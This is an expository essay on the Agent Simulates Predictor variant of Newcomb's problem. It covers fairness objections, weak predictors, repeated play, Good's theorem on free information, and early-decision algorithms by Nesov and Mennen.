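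Wolfgang Schwarz sides with Joyce in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts the causal argument for two-boxing, even though almost all one-boxers leave with a million dollars. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to judge a pattern of behaviour by its results. If Schwarz is right, the strong agent in ASP chooses correctly and the slow one makes the mistake, so ASP is a puzzle only for people who think one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem.

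### Two agents that both take one box

In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubted that ASP is. The predictor in ASP can follow an agent's reasoning only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so two agents that both take one box may get different payoffs. The table compares four agents, assuming that the predictor leaves the closed box empty when it cannot tell what an agent will do.

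| Agent | Choice | Can the predictor foresee it? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent that one-boxes | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Fast agent with a simple rule to one-box whatever it calculates | One box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Fast agent that one-boxes after a long and intricate calculation | One box | No | $0 |
| Fast agent that simulates the predictor and takes the better-paying action | Both boxes | Yes | $1,000 |

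Leong objects that the agent that gets nothing makes the same choice as the two that get a million. It loses because of how it reached that choice, so ASP fails the definition of a fair problem.

The complaint of unfairness doesn't excuse Drescher's agent for getting only $1,000. The predictor understands this agent and correctly expects it to take both boxes, so the agent gets what any other agent would get after the same correct prediction. The unfairness matters when the agent tries to avoid this loss, because it then has to one-box for reasons that the predictor can follow.

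That requirement is looser than the alphabetical one, because the predictor in ASP rewards any procedure that leads to one box and is simple enough to understand, while the eccentric rewards only one procedure. But weak predictors may take shortcuts that bring them closer to the eccentric. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, gave an example in the episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). He had taken part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated only if the opponent's code contained a particular string that stood for a promise to cooperate. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense on reflection, but that it could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent. A program that was going to cooperate but lacked the string would have lost out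 because of how its code looked.

Wei Dai questioned whether fairness matters here. In his view, a problem is worth solving if it captures something about the real world, and ASP captures something about bargaining. He also saw no reason why doing well in ASP should mean doing badly elsewhere. If one theory handles problems like ASP and another handles the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply the right theory. Leong suspected that there would be a trade-off. He was also more willing to accept that greater predictive power can hurt an agent, since in some games the other players have a reason to get rid of an agent that is too rational.

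In ASP, an agent using Dai's combined theory has to calculate which kind of problem it faces. If it calculates too much, it may learn the prediction or become too complicated for the predictor to follow, so this step would have to be quick and simple.

Slepnev said in the same discussion that he had defined three classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory, all basically equivalent. The first consists of single-player games drawn as decision trees, the second of programs with a halting oracle, and the third of formulas in provability logic, which describes what a theory can prove about its own proofs. ASP doesn't fit any of them. He hadn't found a class of fair problems for programs without oracles, and he agreed with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit.

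### How weak a predictor can be

Critics of ASP have a more radical objection, which is that a weak enough "predictor" predicts nothing. Imagine a one-line program that always returns "two boxes", with a comment claiming that this output is based only on knowledge that the agent will take both. The closed box is always empty, so every sensible agent takes both boxes, and the program is right about all of them. Nobody would advise an agent to take one box in the hope of changing the program's output.

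A payoff-maximizing agent sees the same output, "two boxes", whether it runs Drescher's predictor or the one-line program. The difference is that Drescher's predictor would have filled the box for an agent with a simple rule to one-box, while the one-line program would not. An agent that can read the source code can easily tell these two apart, but many predictors lie between them, including some that recognize only the very simplest one-boxers. Even defenders of ASP accept that an agent should ignore a sufficiently weak predictor.

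Suppose an agent has not yet run the predictor and thinks there is a probability *q* that the predictor would recognize a firm disposition to one-box. Otherwise the box will be empty. As a rough calculation, the disposition is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000. The disposition is therefore worth more if *q* is above 0.1%, so it can be worth having even with a very poor predictor. For the one-line program, *q* is zero, so the disposition is worth nothing. This calculation applies only before the agent runs the predictor. Once the agent has found the box to be empty, it gains nothing by one-boxing, whichever kind of predictor it faced.

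Critics also argue that the description of ASP is barely consistent. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor can make the predictor wrong by running its program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. This trick, called diagonalization, works against any predictor the agent can run to the end, so it seems odd to assume both that the agent is much stronger and that the predictor is reliable.

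The reply is that the agent could do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. The payoffs support this. Suppose the predictor is sound and fills the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. It can't prove this about a contrarian agent, because the contrarian would respond by taking both boxes and the proof would be wrong, so the box is empty. The contrarian sees that the predictor expects two-boxing, takes one box, and gets $0, which is $1,000 less than the agent that maximizes its payoff. So a weak predictor can be right about agents that maximize their payoff, even though it can't be right about every program, and it provably is right about them in the models where both sides search for proofs.

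### Repeated play

Much of the dispute disappears if the agent and the predictor meet many times. Suppose the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. The agent is learning too, and a slow predictor is simple enough for it to model accurately, so it discovers that the box tends to be full after it has one-boxed for a while. It then one-boxes because giving up the smaller sum now makes later boxes more likely to be full. If the predictor instead studies only the agent's source code, the agent's choices never change what is in later boxes, and the same agent learns to two-box.

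Whether the agent should one-box over repeated rounds depends on how much it values future money. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took only one box in the previous round. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at *d* dollars today, it should one-box when *d* is more than 0.001. If *d* is lower, perhaps because the rounds are centuries apart, it takes both boxes every time.

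Critics of ASP see no mistake in this, because the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later and gets what it prefers. If it could visibly bind itself to take one box next time, it would do so and still take both boxes today. Defenders of ASP reply that this wish to bind itself suggests a flaw, since the agent wants its future self to one-box but will want to two-box when the next round arrives. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency and see the same fault in people who keep planning to start saving next month.

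Even a patient agent has no reason to build a reputation in the last round, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor can foresee this, the box is empty in that round whatever the agent did before. One-boxing in the previous round then brings no later reward either, and the same reasoning can apply to many earlier rounds. Neal excludes repetition from Newcomb's problem. His participants care only about the money from a single episode, so they have no motive to influence later predictions. An agent that one-boxes to build a reputation has therefore not solved the original problem, or ASP as Drescher posed it.

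Defenders can keep the learning even if the game is played only once. The predictor could be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It could learn from versions of the encounter in which both sides have less computing power, and be accurate the first time it meets the full-sized agent. A contributor to *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* described a long sequence of such encounters, where both sides can work out what happened in all the earlier ones. If the agents follow a consistent policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever their source code looks like. This version of ASP is fair because the payoff then depends only on the policy.

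The critics then ask how the agent knows that the predictor will be right the first time. It must have learned this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it has also learned that one-boxing leads predictors to fill the box, and the problem becomes ordinary repeated play. Defenders suggest that the agent could learn by spending part of its thinking time practising on small problems chosen at random. By trying to do as well as possible in each one separately, it could discover that being predictable sometimes leads to a better result. If it discovers this too late, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do.

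In a model from the critics' side, an agent can learn to do something very like declining to compute. In each round, the predictor reads the agent's current state and tries to simulate what it will do. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too demanding for the predictor to copy. Otherwise, the predictor may assume that the agent will take both boxes. A learning agent can discover the rule "if I run nothing too demanding and take one box, the box will be full". Following this rule earns $1,000,000 per round, so the agent learns to follow it unless it can find a way to exploit the predictor. It avoids demanding calculations for the same reason that it would avoid any other act that loses it money. But it needs many rounds to learn that they do, and an agent that faces ASP only once has no such experience.

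### Possibly being the predictor's simulation

Another argument implies that two-boxing can be a mistake even under causal decision theory, if the chooser may be the predictor's simulation. Neal made this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Scott Aaronson made a similar one in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), describing the real and simulated choosers as "tethered together" by common interests.

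In his 2026 paper, Neal gives a probability of one half to your being the real participant and one half to your being the simulation. If you are the real participant, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. The expected advantage of one-boxing is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, which is $499,500. This assumes that a simulated participant wants the real one to do well. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is.

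One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of being the simulation is more than about 0.1%. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes a similar point about a version where the chooser can see into both boxes. Someone who sees a full box may still be a simulation to whom the predictor is showing an imaginary full box. The argument therefore still holds when the chooser knows what is in the box, and one might expect it to work in ASP too.

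The predictor in ASP is too weak to run the agent. Suppose the predictor's program takes a million steps. The agent runs all of them before it chooses, so a complete simulation of the agent would take more than a million steps, which is more than the predictor's program can run. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it has done more computation than the predictor ever does, and it can conclude that it is the real agent. The agent couldn't be sure it had done the calculation if a predictor could start a copy of it at the last step, with a made-up result already in its memory, but Drescher's predictor doesn't run any part of the agent.

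Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of a human would require simulation. A less accurate predictor could rely on categories, for example by expecting philosophy graduate students to take both boxes because most of them do. He thinks two-boxing is right against such a predictor, since the choice doesn't affect the prediction. In ASP, the predictor is highly accurate without simulating the agent. Neal's reason for two-boxing still applies, because the agent's choice doesn't affect a proof the predictor has already found.

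A defender of one-boxing could try to argue without assuming that the predictor simulates the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider the idea that an agent should identify with anything that will act exactly as it does. An accurate prediction would then count as a copy of the agent, even if the predictor never simulated it. They prove that such beliefs can lead causal decision theory to recommend the policy that looks best in advance, but only under certain conditions. All their methods require the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing. A predictor that fills the box only when it can prove the agent will one-box breaks this condition, because it fills the box for an agent certain to one-box and leaves it empty for one that does so 99.9% of the time.

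Working out the prediction also makes it hard for the agent to treat the prediction as a copy of itself. The agent would have to believe that the prediction will match whichever action it takes, but it knows that only one action will match.

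## Deciding to stop thinking before the prediction is known

If taking both boxes in ASP is a mistake, the most direct way to avoid it is to choose before knowing the prediction. A fixed limit on proof length makes the agent do this, but the limit applies even when ignorance doesn't help. A more flexible agent would think briefly, realize that further thinking would cost it the million dollars, and act at once.

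### Declining to compute, lacking power and saving effort

An agent declines to compute when it skips a calculation it could finish, because it expects that knowing the result would lead to a worse outcome. The slow agent in ASP doesn't meet this definition because it couldn't finish the calculation.

Stopping to save effort is also different. A chess player with two minutes left stops analyzing a position because time is short, but would be glad to know the best move. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a decision theory for such cases, in which an agent chooses among algorithms and its utility can depend on how much computation the chosen algorithm uses. If a calculation costs $50 in computer time and would improve a decision by $20, the agent should skip it.

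We can tell the two motives apart by imagining that the agent is offered the answer for free. An agent that was only saving effort would accept it, but one that declines to compute would refuse and would even pay not to hear it. In ASP, if the predictor can foresee whether the agent will listen, staying ignorant is worth up to $999,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

There is no penalty for computing in ASP, so the agent needs some other reason not to compute. A well-known theorem seems to show that no such reason can exist.

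### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent's decision. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow summarize the theorem as advice to look before you leap if looking is free, meaning that it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity.

They illustrate it with a bet that wins $1 if a certain racehorse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. The bettor can listen to a free tip before deciding. Suppose the bettor gives the horse an even chance, thinks the tipster equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and expects either forecast to be right 80% of the time. Without the tip, the bet has an expected value of zero. With it, the bettor bets only after a favourable forecast. That happens half the time, and the bet is then worth 80 cents minus 20 cents, or 60 cents, so listening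 is worth 30 cents on average. If the tipster were useless, the bettor could ignore the forecast and lose nothing.

The general proof is almost as short. Write P(r) for the probability that the observation gives result r, and V(a, r) for the expected payoff of act a when the result is r. The agent can expect the following amounts:

```
choose now:     max over a of [ sum over r of P(r) × V(a, r) ]
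observe first:  sum over r of P(r) × [ max over a of V(a, r) ]
```

An agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever the result would have been. An agent that observes first can take the best act for each result, so the second line is never smaller than the first. The two lines are equal if a single act is best after every result.

The theorem covers calculation as well as observation. Skyrms, who found a version of it in Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes from the 1920s, showed in *The Value of Knowledge* that it assumes little about how beliefs change, so the agent might only think. The agent does have to trust its future opinion, which means that if it supposes it will give a statement a probability of 0.8 after thinking, its current probability for the statement under that supposition should also be 0.8. An agent that trusts its own arithmetic meets this condition, so if it avoids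 a free calculation, its situation must violate some other assumption of the theorem.

### The assumption that fails

Good's proof assumes that making an observation does not affect anything the payoffs depend on. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which this assumption fails. Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, which used it up.

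Running the predictor's program does not affect the closed box so directly. But the two lines above require P(r) to be the same whether or not the agent observes, and in ASP it is not. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the box is full, and treats that figure as fixed. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more after either result, so both lines come to $901,000, and the calculation neither helps nor hurts. In fact, an agent that calculates will take both boxes and the predictor will foresee this, so the agent should expect an empty box and $1,000. The 90% figure applies only to an agent that will stop early and take one box, which should expect $900,000.

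Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, separates performing an experiment from learning its result, which makes it possible to locate the failure exactly. His version of the theorem has three conditions:

1. Performing the experiment without learning the result does not change the expected payoff of any bet.
2. Given a particular result, learning it does not change the expected payoff of any bet.
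3. Each result is equally likely whether or not the agent learns it.

ASP satisfies the first condition, because a sealed machine could run the predictor's program and erase the answer without costing the agent anything. It satisfies the second because a full box holds $1,000,000 whether or not the agent knows it is full. It violates the third because the program outputs "one box" if the agent will choose without learning the output, and "two boxes" if the agent will learn it. Pruss sets aside cases like Newcomb's problem when he applies the theorem.

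Economists know a more familiar failure of this kind, in which people can end up worse off because of how others respond to someone acquiring information. Hirshleifer showed this in 1971, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose a genetic test is free and accurate, but an insurer sells cover only to people who have not taken it. Avoiding the test can be sensible on any decision theory, because taking it causes the insurer to refuse.

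In ASP, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent starts thinking, so calculating cannot cause the box to be empty. Whether the agent has a reason to stop therefore depends on its decision theory. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory but fails in evidential decision theory. In his example, the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers a free peek into the closed box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential agent refuses because it knows it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that this would be evidence of an empty box.

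An agent that declines to compute in ASP refuses the same kind of offer, except that it is offered a calculation instead of a peek. A causal agent normally has no reason to refuse either one, and Skyrms, who proposed a causal theory himself, regards one-boxing as an anomaly in the evidential theory. A causal agent would stop early if the predictor watched it think before filling the box, because stopping would then cause the box to be full. An updateless agent can safely accept the peek but not the calculation, because Dai's theory sets aside what the agent observes but not what it calculates.

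People may have other reasons to avoid free information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that rationality can require people to avoid it if they are unsure they will update correctly on what they learn. Ahmed and Salow imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand can be at any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, when one can judge its position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of these are even. A bettor who looks would then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and would lose because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, the glance makes odd seem more likely, so it is better not to look.

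The agent in ASP has neither problem. It can foresee that it will learn the prediction exactly, respond to it correctly, and still end up with less money.

Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than Good's, that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can freely do so. You choose from all the rules that link answers to acts, including those that give the same act for every answer. ASP has four such rules: take one box either way, take both either way, do what the predictor expected, or do the opposite. An agent that could adopt and keep to any of them would take one box either way. Calculating the prediction doesn't give Drescher's agent this choice, because once it knows the prediction it always takes both boxes. Ahmed and Salow hold that looking is rational only as a way of making the act depend on the answer, so in their view it isn't rational for this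 agent.

### Nesov's quick decision

Slepnev relayed Vladimir Nesov's suggestion that a strong agent might avoid the trap by not simulating the predictor. It would instead decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, to give the predictor a chance to work out what it would do. The agent would thus choose to be as ignorant of the prediction, and as easy to predict, as the slow agent. Slepnev did not know how to formalize this in general, but thought it might one day lead to a good solution.

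*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) sketches a version for agents that search for proofs. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. If the agent proves within the first M steps of its own search that the predictor expects one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

The agent never has to act on this rule, although the rule looks self-defeating. If the agent found such a proof, the predictor would have proved that the agent takes one box, and the agent would then take both. A sound predictor cannot prove something false, so the agent cannot find the proof within M steps. This is the chicken rule applied to the predictor's conclusion instead of the agent's own action. The agent may still be able to prove the conditional it needs to compare its options, "if I take one box, the predictor expects one box".

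Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does expect one-boxing, this can be proved by writing out the predictor's run, and an agent that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length must find that proof. Nesov replied that the agent stops before its search gets that far. It acts as soon as it finds the conditional proof, and M is very small compared with what the agent could search. The special rule therefore still works only if the agent stops before it could write out the predictor's run. Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one box.

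Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat in this way. Nesov tentatively answered that the agent might do it for all sorts of facts, as long as it could still predict them by assuming what it would choose. He thought this combination might be what it means to control an event.

### Mennen's algorithm

Alex Mennen turned early decision into an algorithm in *An approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem*. MIRI (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the post among new research in its May newsletter. The central requirement is that the agent settles its output soon enough for the predictor to simulate the reasoning that led to it. In outline, an agent of this kind could work as follows:

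1. It starts with a small budget of steps, well below what the predictor can simulate.
2. Within this budget, it estimates the payoff of taking each action immediately. It doesn't run the predictor's program, but it can reason in general terms about what the predictor would conclude about an agent that acts now.
3. Still within the budget, it estimates the payoff of thinking for longer, taking into account what the predictor would conclude about an agent that does so.
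4. If one of the immediate actions has the highest estimate, it takes that action and halts. Otherwise, it goes on to use the rest of its computing power.

In ASP, the agent estimates that taking one box now leads to a full box and that thinking longer leads to an empty one, so it takes one box and halts. In a chess game, it would estimate that more thought leads to better moves, and would keep thinking. It would also keep thinking if an opponent won money by guessing its choice, because it would want to be hard to predict.

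Mennen intended the algorithm as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not as a fully general one. It does not handle two kinds of problem that came up in discussion.

In one kind, the agent earns a reward for outputting the simulation that it is supposed to avoid. Suppose ASP pays an extra $500 to an agent that prints its choice of boxes and a complete record of the predictor's run. An agent that stops early gets $1,000,000 but misses the $500. An agent that simulates the predictor first can print the record, but then takes both boxes and gets only $1,500. An agent that commits to one box and then runs the simulation gets $1,000,500, the best result.

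Mennen replied that the algorithm would need to change, but did not find this alarming. While the predictor could still follow its reasoning, the agent would look for ways to divide its output into pieces and consider choosing each piece separately. It could then choose its boxes immediately and leave the record for later. It would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to use on each, and would adopt the division with the highest expected payoff.

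Mennen also noted that, under this repair, the agent may need to prove in advance that it will print the correct record. This is a problem because an agent generally cannot prove within its own theory that its later reasoning is sound. He suggested giving the simulation to a separate subroutine that is easier to reason about. A subroutine that only runs the predictor's program and prints each step is much simpler to analyze than an agent that weighs payoffs.

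In the other kind of problem, the agent needs the result of the simulation to act. Suppose both boxes are locked, and the code that opens them comes from the complete record of the predictor's run. An agent that declines to run the simulation can't open either box. Dividing the output doesn't help in the same way, because the agent needs the record to carry out its choice. Mennen had no good answer to this objection.

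A sealed subroutine could work out the code and open the closed box without reporting the prediction to the rest of the agent. Part of the system would then have the result and still take one box because of an earlier decision. This goes beyond declining to compute. The agent would be relying on a commitment that holds even after the prediction has been calculated, and the predictor would have to be able to foresee that it will hold.

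### When stopping early pays

Suppose the agent can afford 10¹² steps of computation, the predictor can afford 10⁹, and a quick decision takes 10⁶. Let q be the probability that the predictor fills the closed box for an agent that decides quickly and takes one box. Let p be the probability that it fills the box for an agent that thinks for a long time and takes both. The expected payoffs are:

```
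stop early, take one box:     q × $1,000,000
think long, take both boxes:  p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Stopping early is better when q − p is greater than 0.001. The table applies this to four invented cases.

| q | p | Stop early | Think long | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | $950,000 | $21,000 | Stop early |
| 0.002 | 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Stop early |
| 0.5 | 0.4995 | $500,000 | $500,500 | Think long |
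| 0.3 | 0.3 | $300,000 | $301,000 | Think long |

Only the difference between q and p matters. A predictor that is equally generous to every agent gives the agent no reason to stop. A causal agent treats q and p as equal for every predictor, so it never stops early for this reason.

The threshold of 0.001 is the $1,000 in the open box divided by the $1,000,000 in the closed one. If the open box held $100,000, the two probabilities would have to differ by more than 0.1. The threshold also rises if thinking longer is useful for something else. With $1,000 in the open box, an agent that would earn an extra $50,000 by finishing its calculations should stop only if the difference is more than 0.051.

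With the standard payoffs, the agent doesn't need precise estimates. If it can tell that the predictor is much more likely to reward a quick one-boxer than a long thinker, it can stop. But it has to make this judgment within its first million steps, when its beliefs are least reliable. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later, but that thinking only briefly gives bad results. Logical induction, which the post calls the best theory of logical uncertainty so far, guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of early beliefs. The agent must at least recognize at this early stage how unreliable its estimates are, or it will sometimes stop when it should have continued.

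An agent that relies on proofs has a harder task than one that relies on probabilities. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent may be able to prove quickly that, if it takes one box now, its run will be short enough for the predictor to find such a proof. It can then conclude, without knowing whether the predictor's theory is sound, that stopping now pays $1,000,000.

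To justify stopping, however, the agent also has to show that it could not get $1,001,000 by thinking for longer and then taking both boxes. This requires knowing that the predictor will not mistakenly prove that the agent takes one box. If the agent cannot prove that the predictor's theory is sound, it may have to check the predictor's conclusions directly, and after doing so it may no longer be simple enough to predict. So it may not know enough to justify stopping until stopping can no longer help. An agent that works with probabilities can stop if it merely thinks the predictor is unlikely to make this mistake.

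### The decision to stop must also be quick

An agent that doesn't know the prediction may still find the box empty. For example, an agent might spend 10¹¹ steps considering whether to simulate the predictor, decide against it, and take one box. A predictor limited to 10⁹ steps cannot follow this deliberation unless there is a shortcut. The agent may then get nothing, like the fast one-boxer in Leong's objection whose reasoning was too intricate to foresee. A comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* says more generally that an agent that thinks more may miss a chance to cooperate because it has become too hard to predict.

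So the predictor has to follow every step from the start of the program to the choice, including reading the problem, recognizing that it resembles ASP, estimating q and p, and comparing the options. If the predictor works by simulation and needs 100 of its own steps for each of the agent's, a quick decision of 10⁶ steps takes it 10⁸ steps, well within its limit. If it needs 10,000 steps for each, the same decision takes it 10¹⁰ steps, and it cannot finish. The agent would then have to decide within 100,000 steps.

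The agent also cannot use a long calculation to choose the size of its budget, because those steps count as well. It has to start with an amount of thinking that its designer wrote into the code. The designer does not need to fix the right limit for each problem, since the agent can extend its search when it sees a reason to. But the starting amount has to be large enough for a sensible estimate and small enough for the predictors that the agent will meet.

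Finally, the quick stage has to end with the choice itself. If the agent outputs "one box" and halts after 10⁶ steps, a predictor can learn the choice by simulating those steps, even if the agent could have continued for 10¹². If the quick stage ends only with an intention to take one box, the predictor also has to work out whether the agent will keep to it, and the agent still has almost all of its computing power left. An agent that must wait until tomorrow to pick up the box has all night to run the predictor's program, and if it does, it has the same reason to take both boxes.

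## Whether one can coherently refuse to derive an easy fact

An agent that stops early to avoid learning the prediction has to know which line of thought would reveal it. A person can leave a letter unopened after reading only the name on the envelope, but thinking about a conclusion may be the same thing as reaching it. The argument that nobody can coherently decline to derive an easy fact has three premises:

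1. To avoid a conclusion on purpose, an agent must recognize it as the one to avoid.
2. Recognizing it takes reasoning about it.
3. If the fact is easy, that reasoning already yields the answer.

If all three are true, an agent can decline to derive a fact only if the fact is hard for it to derive, so it matters whether the prediction in ASP is hard or easy for the agent.

### Recognizing a question without its answer

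The first premise does not hold for every kind of ignorance. An agent with a fixed proof-length limit stays ignorant of the prediction without recognizing anything, because its designer chose the limit. But declining is deliberate, so the agent must have some idea of what it is declining to compute.

The agent has to recognize a question, such as "what does the predictor's program return?" That is enough if either answer would do harm. If only one would, the agent couldn't screen it out without learning the answer, just as a patient who wants to hear only good test results can't sort them without looking. Drescher's agent would take both boxes after either answer, and the predictor would foresee this, so the agent is like a patient who would rather not hear either result and can leave the envelope sealed.

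The agent does have to reason about the prediction to discover this, so the second premise holds. But it only has to work out what it would do after each of two possible answers, which takes a few lines, while finding the correct answer may take a billion steps. The agent can therefore know that the prediction is derivable, because the predictor's program stops within a billion steps and the agent has enough compute to run it. It can also know that deriving the prediction would be harmful, all without knowing what the prediction is.

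An agent that declines to compute has to be in this state. By the third premise, it can't be in this state when the fact is easy, because whatever shows that the fact is derivable also shows what the fact is.

### Two digits of pi and a one-line program

Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 to anyone who, according to a reliable prediction, will get through the day without learning a certain digit of pi. Suppose first that it is the millionth digit. A contestant with a laptop knows that a standard program would produce it almost at once, and that running the program would cost $1,000. The contestant can coherently decline to run it, because understanding the question requires only reading the digit's position, which gives no hint of its value. Although a computer can find the digit quickly, it is not easy in the sense that matters here, because finding it takes a calculation that understanding the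 question does not.

Suppose the sponsor chooses the first digit instead. Nearly everyone who understands the question already knows that the answer is 3, so they have nothing left to refuse to derive. Someone who had forgotten it could draw a circle of diameter 1, whose circumference is pi. A regular hexagon inscribed in the circle has six sides of length one half, so its perimeter is 3, and a square drawn around the circle has a perimeter of 4. Pi lies between the two. A contestant who sees that the first digit has a derivation this short has probably just gone through it, so the third premise holds.

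The contestant might try to avoid this with a rule that ignores content, such as never considering a question that contains the word "pi". A separate part of a program could enforce such a rule by matching text without understanding it. But the rule would also block harmless questions about the area of a pond, and it would miss questions that lead to the same fact without using the word. Anyone who works out how many whole diameters a wheel travels in one turn has found the first digit of pi. To stay ignorant of an easy fact, an agent also has to avoid every easy question whose answer reveals it, and identifying those questions requires reasoning about the fact.

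The last case is a predictor whose code anyone can read at a glance:

```
def predictor(agent_source):
    return "full"
```

Suppose the predictor's program ignores the agent and always fills the closed box. An agent has to read the code to find out what problem it faces, and reading it reveals the output. The agent can't avoid learning the output, but it also has no reason to, since the box is full whatever it chooses. It should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

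A plain output can harm the agent only if it also depends on how the agent chooses. For example, a capable predictor might study the agent first and then write a one-line program that records its conclusion. Reading that line would be equivalent to seeing inside the closed box. An updateless agent that receives the line as an observation can ignore it and take one box. But in Slepnev's model the agent has all the code from the start, so there is no earlier point of view from which the line is unknown. If the agent compares payoffs with the contents held fixed, it takes both boxes, and the capable predictor foresees this and writes "empty". Declining to compute can't help here, because the agent can read the line without calculating anything. It would have to take one box despite knowing the line.

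Drescher's predictor takes a long time to run, so simulating it resembles finding the millionth digit. The agent can therefore coherently refuse to run the simulation.

### Whether a rational agent may be unsure of a digit

The contestant with the laptop is unsure of the millionth digit. This uncertainty is already irrational under standard probability theory, which requires logical omniscience.

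Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that meets this standard, a video-game player called Alexei who can hold the entire game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game. He may press a button to learn which game he is in, but he never gains anything by changing how he thinks. They contrast him with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about and too small to contain a full model of it, and only an agent like her can choose whether to finish a line of reasoning.

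The standard theory's argument for its demand goes back to the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone who is 10% confident that the millionth digit is a 7 should be willing to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $10 if the digit is a 7. If it is not, the bet pays in no logically possible world, so the buyer has accepted a certain loss. According to the argument, a rational person would not do that, and so would not have been 10% confident.

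The philosopher Ian Hacking answered this argument in 1967. A certain loss shows that someone is irrational only if that person can see that it is certain. Hacking therefore considered all the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out by looking or by reasoning, and called them personally possible. Before the calculation, a world in which the digit is a 7 is still personally possible, and in that world the buyer gains $9.10. From the buyer's point of view, the bet is a gamble rather than a certain loss, so the argument no longer rules out the 10% confidence.

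On this account, calculation, like observation, removes worlds from the set that a person considers possible. A student who fills in a truth table to test a complicated formula can grow steadily more confident that it is always true, without having been irrational at the start. Someone who declines a calculation leaves some of those worlds in place. Most people can do this for the millionth digit of pi but not for the first, because they ruled out the alternatives to the first digit long ago and can't restore them by choice.

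Hacking's account lets people remain unsure of things they could easily work out. He answered the worry that this excuses laziness by arguing that Good's theorem gives them a reason to do the work whenever the expected benefit outweighs the effort. A trained logician who skips a one-line inference is therefore open to criticism, but a beginner who faces a long derivation may not be. If reasoning took no time or effort, the same theorem would favour doing all of it, so an agent that could compute effortlessly and without limit would normally have no excuse for being unsure of any logical fact.

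ASP is an exception, because Good's theorem fails there for an agent that treats its thinking as evidence about the prediction. Hacking's account allows the agent to be ignorant of the prediction, and the theorem's failure gives it a reason to stay ignorant.

### Inferring that the box is full

The agent also has a much shorter route to the prediction than the simulation. Suppose it has quickly settled on one box and knows that the predictor can follow quick decisions. It can then reason as follows:

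1. I will take one box.
2. The predictor can follow the reasoning that led me to this choice.
3. So the predictor expects me to take one box.
4. It fills the closed box whenever it expects this.
5. So the closed box is full.

The agent has simulated nothing, and it can't easily avoid this inference by doubting one of the steps. It chose one box because it believed that the predictor would follow its reasoning and fill the box, so the stronger its reason for that choice, the more confident it is that the box is full. If it thought the predictor was 95% likely to do this, it is now 95% sure that the box is full.

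So ignorance of the contents can't explain why this agent takes only one box. An agent that was unsure of the contents would still be tempted to take both, since the second box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one holds.

An agent that is going to take both boxes can likewise infer that the closed box is empty. In the discussion of *Example decision theory problem*, a reader argued that AIXI would lose Newcomb's original problem for a similar reason. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an idealized agent that weighs every environment a program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reader thought AIXI could work out fairly easily what was in the box, and would then treat the contents as fixed and take both boxes. The predictor could follow this reasoning just as easily, so AIXI would find the closed box empty.

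A simple program may never make the inference. If it outputs "one box" as soon as one estimate exceeds the other, as in Mennen's proposal to decide early, it halts before it represents its own choice as a fact. Halting early does not help an agent that has to wait to collect the box, or one that monitors its own reasoning closely enough to see which option it is about to choose.

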